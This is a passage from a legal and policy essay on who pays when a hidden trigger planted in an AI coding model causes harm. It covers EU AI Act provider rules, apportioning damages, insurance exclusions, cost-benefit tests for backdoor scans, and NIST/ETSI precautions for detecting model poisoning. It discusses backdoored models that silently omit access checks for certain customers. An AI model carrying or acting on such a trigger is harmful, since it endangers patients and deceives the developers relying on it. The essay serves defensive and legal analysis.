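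A better rule would hold commercial releasers liable for any trigger in the weights at release, and unpaid authors liable only if they planted a trigger or knowingly concealed one. Some patients harmed by a volunteer's model would then go uncompensated, unless the downstream developer that sold it could pay.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The EU AI Act sets out who must satisfy regulators, not who must compensate a patient, but a claimant can still cite it as evidence of who should have checked the model. Most duties fall on the "provider", normally the company that developed the model and put it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider. If a developer uploads its model to another company's repository,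 the developer, not the host, is the provider.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Companies that don't know that figure and cannot estimate it use a third of 10²⁵ calculations as the threshold if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise.

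Fine-tuning rarely comes near this threshold. The computing power needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of training text. If the original developer used 10 trillion word fragments and the downstream developer fine-tunes on 50,000 examples of 1,000 fragments each, the fine-tuning uses 50 million fragments, or one 200,000th of the original amount. The downstream developer would need to do about 67,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach the one-third threshold.

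The threshold therefore has little to do with hidden behaviour, which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to produce in Anthropic's joint experiment. The European Commission set it high to spare most companies that adapt models from these obligations, according to its *General FAQ*, which also notes that the guidelines do not bind courts.

Even a company above the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and new training data, not the rest of the model, which may contain an inherited trigger. But a company that becomes the provider of a modified model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties for such models.

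For high-risk systems, the test of who counts as the provider does not depend on computing power. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A contractor that turned a general assistant into a tool for sorting emergency patients would take on all the provider's duties. The original provider would no longer be responsible for that system under the Act, though it would normally have to cooperate. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibility along the supply chain.

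### Dividing a $10 million award

Suppose a stranger altered the copy of the model that the downstream developer downloaded, so the original developer is not at fault. A jury awards the patient $10 million. It assigns 70 per cent of the fault to the stranger, whom nobody can find, 20 per cent to the downstream developer for failing to check for tampering, and 10 per cent to the contractor.

In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $2 million from the developer and $1 million from the contractor. The patient, who did nothing wrong, bears the other $7 million.

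Section 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* would change this. If a defendant is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong, it also owes the wrongdoer's share. The downstream developer should have guarded against tampering, so it owes $9 million. The contractor still owes $1 million, because its fault was that it did not review the code, and nobody expected it to look for a doctored model. (If the jury had also assigned fault to the thieves, the contractor might owe their share, since access checks exist to keep thieves out.)

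| Rule | Downstream developer owes | Contractor owes | Patient can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Section 14 | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Missing share divided in proportion to fault | $6.67 million | $3.33 million | $10 million |
| California, if $6 million is for financial losses such as treatment and lost earnings | Up to $6.8 million | Up to $6.4 million | $7.2 million |
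| Full joint and several liability | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million | $10 million |

Joint and several liability means the patient can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which can then ask the others to contribute. EU product liability law uses this rule where several companies are liable for the same damage. In negligence cases, California applies it only to financial losses, so each defendant pays only its own share of the $4 million for pain and suffering.

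Indiana's Supreme Court rejected section 14 in a case about a man killed at a motel. The jury had put 97 per cent of the fault on the killer and 2 per cent on the motel's owner. An appeals court had adopted section 14 (Case Clips, 2012), but the Supreme Court held that the state's statute requires juries to compare deliberate wrongs with careless ones and makes each defendant liable only for its own share (*Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, reproduced in Case Clips, 2013). The court also thought it would be odd to make the owner pay the killer's share when Indiana law would not let the owner recover it from the killer.

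The court listed Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as taking a similar approach. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its share by blaming a crime it should have guarded against. Under the Indiana court's approach, a jury may still assign more fault to a careless owner than to the criminal.

The Indiana rule has the strange effect that the company that should have caught the tampering is likely to pay less when the planter is more wicked, because the planter's share of the fault is then larger. Section 14 avoids this, although charging $9 million to a company with 20 per cent of the fault seems harsh. Section 14 does not help the patient if the trigger was an accident, because there is then no intentional wrongdoer whose share someone else could owe.

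### What insurers cover and exclude

A judgment for $9 million is worth only what the downstream developer can pay. If the developer has $500,000 and an insurance policy that pays at most $2 million, the patient collects $2.5 million from the developer and $1 million from the contractor. The total of $3.5 million is not much more than the patient would collect under the Indiana rule.

Until recently, many policies did not mention AI. Fenwick, a US law firm, says that cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, while technology errors-and-omissions policies, which insure firms against claims over faulty work, could cover software failures. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls such unstated cover "silent AI" and compares it with the "silent cyber" cover that insurers began to exclude about twenty years ago.

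Insurers worry that one AI error can produce thousands of identical claims. Lyons gives the example of a camera system on a production line that approves an entire faulty batch before anyone notices. A hidden trigger in a popular model creates the same risk of many identical claims.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them:

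- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that insures products and completed work.

Lyons notes that the definition of generative AI in CG 40 47 includes systems that create code. That exclusion applies to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and US courts often read those words broadly, so it would probably defeat a claim on the contractor's general liability policy for the patient's injury. CG 35 08 would probably defeat the claim too, because the contractor had finished the records system before anyone got hurt. CG 40 48 would not affect the claim.

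The insurer Berkley goes further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors-and-omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. This could remove the cover a contractor would need for the clinic's financial losses. Errors-and-omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If a trigger lies dormant for three years and the insurer adds an exclusion in the meantime, the contractor may have no cover for code it delivered while fully insured.

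Nobody yet knows how many insurers have adopted the new exclusions. An executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to insure a business at all. Brokers have been more critical. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026), the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warns of "real confusion and uncertainty" and describes claims so far as very limited. A colleague added that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. The clinic's case supports that view, since the injury also involved a programmer, thieves and a nurse.

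Many companies have lost their AI cover, and some may not realise it. "Most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies," Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some insurers in Britain are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies.

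Insurance rarely covers those who plant hidden behaviour. Section 533 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying for losses an insured causes wilfully. If the original developer's managers ordered the backdoor, the patient would have to collect from the company's own assets.

Weil and colleagues recommend compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, much as drivers must insure their cars. This would make section 14 far more useful to the patient, but it can work only if insurers will sell policies without the new exclusions. Britain's motor insurers also fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Legislators could create a similar fund for people injured by hidden behaviour when whoever planted it can't be traced, and pay for it with a levy on commercial AI developers. A levy based on revenue would cost unpaid authors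 nothing, and the patient could be compensated without having to find a careless company that could pay $9 million.

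## What care courts and regulators could reasonably expect

In the $10 million example, the downstream developer owes money only because the jury thought it should have checked its download for tampering. But a developer can't check for everything, and jurors need a way to decide when it has done enough. Learned Hand, the judge in the case of the tugs without radios, suggested one in 1947.

### The barge that sank

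On 4 January 1944, men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the ropes that held a barge, the *Anna C*, to a Manhattan pier. Six barges soon broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs that came to help had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the attendant had gone ashore at five o'clock the previous afternoon.

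In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during the working day, and left the owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. He did not require constant attendance, because "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He reasoned that a precaution is due if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. The danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded.

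The attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, but he could have limited the damage afterwards. The formula therefore applies to logs and emergency plans as well as to tests before a sale.

### Is a $20,000 scan worth it?

Suppose a downstream developer can scan a model for $20,000. The scan catches 60 per cent of backdoors, and one model in 2,000 has a backdoor that will cause a loss of $50 million if nobody finds it. (All these figures are invented.) The scan lowers the chance of the loss by 0.6 × 1/2,000, or 3 in 10,000, so on average it saves:

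0.0003 × $50 million = $15,000

That is less than the scan costs, so under the formula the developer may skip it. If the possible loss is $500 million, the same scan saves $150,000 and the developer should pay for it. The saving equals the cost when the possible loss is about $67 million.

The patient's injury and the clinic's expenses came to $5 million in the earlier example, so $50 million is roughly ten such clinics and $500 million is a hundred. A developer with a few health-care customers might not need the scan, while one with many would. (The developer could object that the economic loss rule excludes the clinics' expenses.)

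The result depends heavily on how common backdoors are:

| Share of models with a harmful backdoor | Average saving if the loss is $50 million | Average saving if the loss is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $150,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $1,500 | $15,000 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, so each side's expert can choose one that suits the client.

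The other figures are uncertain too. If the scan wrongly flags one clean model in ten and each investigation costs $50,000, the scan costs about $25,000 once those investigations are included. If cheaper tests have already caught half the backdoors the scan would find, the scan is worth half as much.

There is also good reason to expect more from a model's original developer than from the firms that use the model. If 100 firms build on the same model and each could cause a loss of $50 million, no single firm would have to scan it under the formula, but one scan by the original developer would save $1.5 million on average.

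Cheap precautions are much easier to justify. Checking a model's fingerprint might take an employee an hour and cost $100. Even if only one download in 100,000 has been doctored, the check is worthwhile when the possible loss exceeds $10 million.

### What the formula leaves out

Hand did not expect courts to have figures like these. In *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) he wrote that statistics on probability are never available, and that anyone can estimate only one of the three quantities, the burden of taking care, and often not even that. US judges seldom give jurors the formula and usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done.

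Jurors may also dislike a company that openly weighs the cost of a precaution against the injuries it would prevent. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a thirteen-year-old passenger. The jury heard that Ford had known of inexpensive ways to make the fuel system safer, and awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. A patient's lawyer would want to show jurors a memo in which the downstream developer had rejected a scan because it cost $5,000 more than the injuries it would prevent.

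The formula also ignores who pays and who gets hurt. The developer keeps the $20,000, and the patient suffers the injury.

The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, took a less arithmetical approach in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1966). A ship's crew had carelessly let oil spill into Sydney Harbour, where it caught fire and damaged two other ships. Although the risk of fire was very small, the court held the ship's charterers liable, because a reasonable person does not ignore even a small risk of serious damage without a good reason, and stopping the spill would have cost them nothing. Under this test, a firm would struggle to justify skipping the fingerprint check.

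### Published guidance as evidence

Since the formula seldom gives a firm answer, lawyers will look for published advice that the defendant could have followed. NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gives detailed recommendations for model developers. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, also covers organisations that deploy AI. It counts anyone who adapts a model as a developer, including the firm that sold the coding assistant.

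Neither document is binding in itself. NIST expects organisations to "adapt, customize, and omit items as necessary". NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the New Zealand edition of guidance that Australia first published in 2025, likewise leaves organisations to set priorities by their own risk assessment. In March 2026, agencies from seven more countries signed a revised version that added advice on quarantining AI data and testing it before full adoption, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026).

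NIST is preparing more detailed US advice, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, which will adapt its general security controls to AI. (The title follows an executive order that directed US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) By late October 2026, NIST had released only a concept paper and an annotated outline. It will not require anyone to use the overlays.

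A jury can still treat voluntary guidance as evidence of what a careful company does. The wording helps a jury judge how strongly each step is advised, because ETSI separates what companies "shall" do from what they "should" do, and NIST separates recommendations from steps worth considering. A company that ignored a high-priority recommendation would need to explain why.

The guidance won't always favour the patient. The patient's lawyer could point out that NIST gives high priority to scanning all models for "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and other security issues". The developer's lawyer could reply with NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published eight months later, which says that researchers designed most backdoor defences for image classifiers and fixed triggers, and calls protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem". Both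 lawyers would be right, because a careful company runs a scan but a clean result does not prove much.

### The original developer

Only the original developer can control what data goes into a model's first training. NIST recommends checking the data for signs of poisoning before using it, and noting which data have no known source. ETSI requires developers to document where they obtained public data, and advises them to record each page's address and when they collected it. According to the ETSI standard, developers will probably discover poisoned data after training, "if at all". If somebody later reports that a website was poisoned, the developer can use these records to check whether it used that website.

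Protecting against insiders requires different controls. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies, recommends that whoever changes the data sign the change, and that an append-only record be kept so that no one can alter the data unnoticed. NIST recommends that staff have only indirect access to a model's weights, and lists approval by more than one person among the possible safeguards. With that safeguard, a rogue engineer would need an accomplice or a careless colleague, but managers who ordered a backdoor could approve each other's requests.

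ETSI requires a developer releasing a model to publish fingerprints of the components it shares. This takes almost no effort and lets downstream developers perform the easiest check available to them. A large company that published weights without a fingerprint would find the omission very hard to defend.

Guidance on keeping records is less satisfactory. NIST recommends archiving each release and documenting the whole training process. It gives this a low priority, though it notes that old training data can help to explain a fault. ETSI tells companies that retire a model to "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". Deletion protects secrets and personal data, but it could destroy the best evidence of who planted a trigger. A sensible compromise would be to delete the personal data but keep the weights, the change log and a list of data sources in secure storage for as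 long as injured people can sue.

### The downstream developer

The downstream developer should start by finding out where the model came from. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes guidance from October that puts this step before any testing. The seller's nationality is a poor guide to a model's origins. Cisco research reported in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) found that a country-of-origin label can hide the earlier models a model depends on and the behaviour it inherited from them.

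NSA and its partners also advise companies to strongly consider demanding a formal certificate that a model's training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate would cover only problems the supplier knew about. A bank can ask for one, but a small firm that downloads a free model has nobody to ask. ETSI has a more practical rule for that firm. A company that deploys a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add other safeguards.

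A firm that says it "scanned" the model should explain what it scanned for. Ordinary security software looks for malicious code in the model's files, but a backdoor in the weights is not such code. NIST warns that detecting poisoned models needs new methods.

The next step is to test the model's behaviour. ETSI requires companies to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, but repeating the original developer's evaluations will not reveal a trigger they missed the first time. The downstream developer should vary the test conditions, although neither NIST's list nor ETSI's standard specifies this. An expert witness would have to derive the details from published experiments, which have used dates, countries and types of customer as triggers.

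A firm that already compares the code its assistant writes for a bakery and a clinic can go further by changing other details, one at a time:

- the client's country
- the user's name and employer
- the date, both in the prompt and on the computer's clock, up to several years ahead.

The firm should then check the code itself, not just whether the program runs. NIST recommends treating models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the harm a bad output can do. A firm that follows this advice can catch a fault without knowing that a trigger exists. Automated code scanners often miss a missing access check because they lack information about who should see which record. But anyone can test for this fault by creating two fictional patients, logging in as one and requesting the other's file. The assistant's developer could supply such a test with every records system the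 assistant writes. Preferably, a different model would write the test, in case the assistant leaves out both the test and the check.

Finally, the firm has to test again after fine-tuning, as NIST recommends whenever a developer retrains a model or adds new data. If fine-tuning on careless medical code led the assistant to drop access checks, even perfect tests of the original download would have found nothing. A firm that tested only before fine-tuning would have almost no defence, because it sold a product it had changed and not retested.

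### The deployer

The contractor can't inspect the assistant's weights, but it can control what the assistant can do. ETSI requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. This limit would not have saved the clinic's patient, because the harm came from code that the contractor installed itself. The limit matters much more for agents that can run commands or send files. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarises a guide to using agents carefully that security agencies from five countries published in May 2026.

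The contractor's best precaution in this case would have been the test with two fictional patients. It would have taken less than an hour, and a jury might well think the contractor more careless than either developer for skipping it.

ETSI also requires deployers to log what the system and its users do, but only advises them to analyse the logs. This distinction is sensible for a firm of ten people, which can't read everything its assistant produces. If somebody later discovers a problem, the firm will need the logs to find out which programs the assistant wrote and when.

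The last precaution is a plan for withdrawing the model. NIST recommends deciding in advance when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version, and suggests preparing another way to continue the work. Although a contractor can switch to another coding assistant in a day, a clinic cannot turn off its records system on a busy morning unless it has a substitute, even if only paper records.

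### Common, rare and experimental precautions

Maor (2026) writes in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* that many organisations adopting open-weight models are not dealing with the risks. Reliable surveys are scarce, so judging which precautions are common or rare is partly guesswork.

| Company | Probably common now | Available but rare | Still research |
|---|---|---|---|
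| Original developer | Filtering data, restricting access to weights, publishing fingerprints | Signed record of every data change, two-person approval, source and date for every page | Filters that reliably catch a few hundred poisoned documents |
| Downstream developer | Standard performance tests, malware scans of model files | Comparing results across customers and dates, backdoor scans, comparing the model before and after fine-tuning | Finding any topic-based trigger, removing a backdoor with confidence |
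| Deployer | Code review, restricted accounts, basic logs | Written criteria for withdrawal, a rehearsed replacement, searching logs for differences between customers | Reliable warning when an unknown trigger goes off |

A company that skips a common precaution will usually lose the argument over reasonable care, but a small firm is not careless for doing without a method that exists only in research papers. Most disputes will concern the precautions in the middle column, where the defendant cannot rely on custom alone and the jury has to compare the cost of the precaution with the danger. Several of these are cheap, such as comparing results across customers, so their rarity is a weak excuse for skipping them.

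Regulators could use the same division and require the cheap measures, such as fingerprints, basic records and tests after fine-tuning, from everyone who sells models or products built on them. Backdoor scans are better suited to a rule that depends on the size of the possible loss. Requiring the research methods now would be a mistake, because companies would have to certify results that nobody can yet rely on.

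### When the law should expect more

How much care is reasonable depends most on the danger to outsiders. A firm that sells an assistant for pub quizzes can reasonably do less than one that advertises to hospitals. The duty can also grow without any change in the product. If clinics start buying a general coding assistant in large numbers, its developer should notice and add health care to its tests.

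Expertise also raises the standard of care. Under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, courts take account of knowledge and skills that exceed most people's. A company that has published a method for detecting backdoors but did not use it on its own model should expect a lawyer to ask why.

Inexperience does not lower the standard below that of a reasonable person. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near a neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, but he said he would "chance it". The haystack caught fire and the cottages burned too. His lawyer argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, but the court refused to measure care by each defendant's intelligence. By the same reasoning, a start-up whose founders know little about AI security should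 hire someone with that expertise before selling to clinics.

The farmer's other mistake was ignoring a warning. NIST recommends monitoring databases of vulnerabilities and incidents, so never reading them is a risky defence for a developer. General warnings add only a little to what a company must do. For example, Minnich and colleagues explain that poisoned model files can let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer, which gives every buyer a reason to check its sources.

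A credible warning about a particular model makes a scan much easier to justify. Suppose the warning raises the chance of a harmful backdoor from one in 2,000 to one in 20. The $20,000 scan then avoids $1.5 million in expected losses, even if the possible loss is only $50 million. Switching to another free model may be cheaper still. A rumour from a competitor deserves less weight, but a firm should at least try to reproduce the behaviour, which may take only an afternoon.

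### After someone finds the trigger

Once the downstream developer has confirmed the trigger, the rarity of backdoors no longer matters, and the remaining uncertainty is how soon someone will get hurt. If suspending health-care work for a week would cost the developer $10,000, and continuing it would carry a one per cent chance of a $3 million injury to a patient, the expected loss from continuing is $30,000 and the developer should suspend the work. If the developer runs the assistant on its own servers, it can do this at once.

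Stopping the assistant does not repair the programs it has already written. Every records system it built for a clinic may still lack an access check, and the developer may be the only company that knows why. The developer's warning should therefore list the affected versions and dates and include instructions for testing the finished software. ETSI requires developers to tell deployers about security threats the developers cannot resolve, and deployers to tell users. It says the message should describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it.

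In US product liability law, section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* sets out when a seller has to warn customers after the sale. The test is whether a reasonable person would do so, and courts consider four things:

- whether the seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk
- whether it can identify the people in danger, who probably don't know about it
- whether a warning would reach them and they could act on it
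- whether the risk is serious enough to justify the cost.

The downstream developer meets all four conditions easily, because it has a list of paying customers. An original developer that gave away its weights may not know who has them. It can still publish a notice, replace the faulty files and ask the host to warn people who visit the model's page, but some copies will stay in use.

American law rarely requires more than a warning. Section 11 makes a seller liable for not recalling a product only if a government ordered the recall, or if the seller began one and carried it out carelessly. German law requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after the sale, and sometimes other companies' additions to them. In 1986 the Federal Court of Justice applied this duty to Honda after a rider died on a motorcycle fitted with another company's fairing. By analogy, a German court might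 expect a developer to warn the public if it knew that someone else's popular fine-tuned version of its model was dangerous.

A public warning also tells thieves which systems to attack. The developer could tell its customers privately, give them a few days to repair their software, and then publish the details. ETSI requires developers to have a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, and that policy is a good place to set the timetable before anyone is under pressure. If the developer waited several months, it would appear to be putting its sales ahead of patients' safety.

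The developer also has to decide what to do with the model. Rebuilding it is slow and expensive, and extra training may only hide the behaviour, so the safest quick fix is usually to return to a version without the trigger or replace the model, and then run all the tests again. In October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). The practices concern agents, but a company with no plan for a faulty model will now find it harder to argue that such planning was unheard of.

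A contractor that does nothing about a clear warning will probably bear much of the later loss. The developer can't rely on this if it sent only a vague email about "improved security", because a busy programmer would have deleted it.
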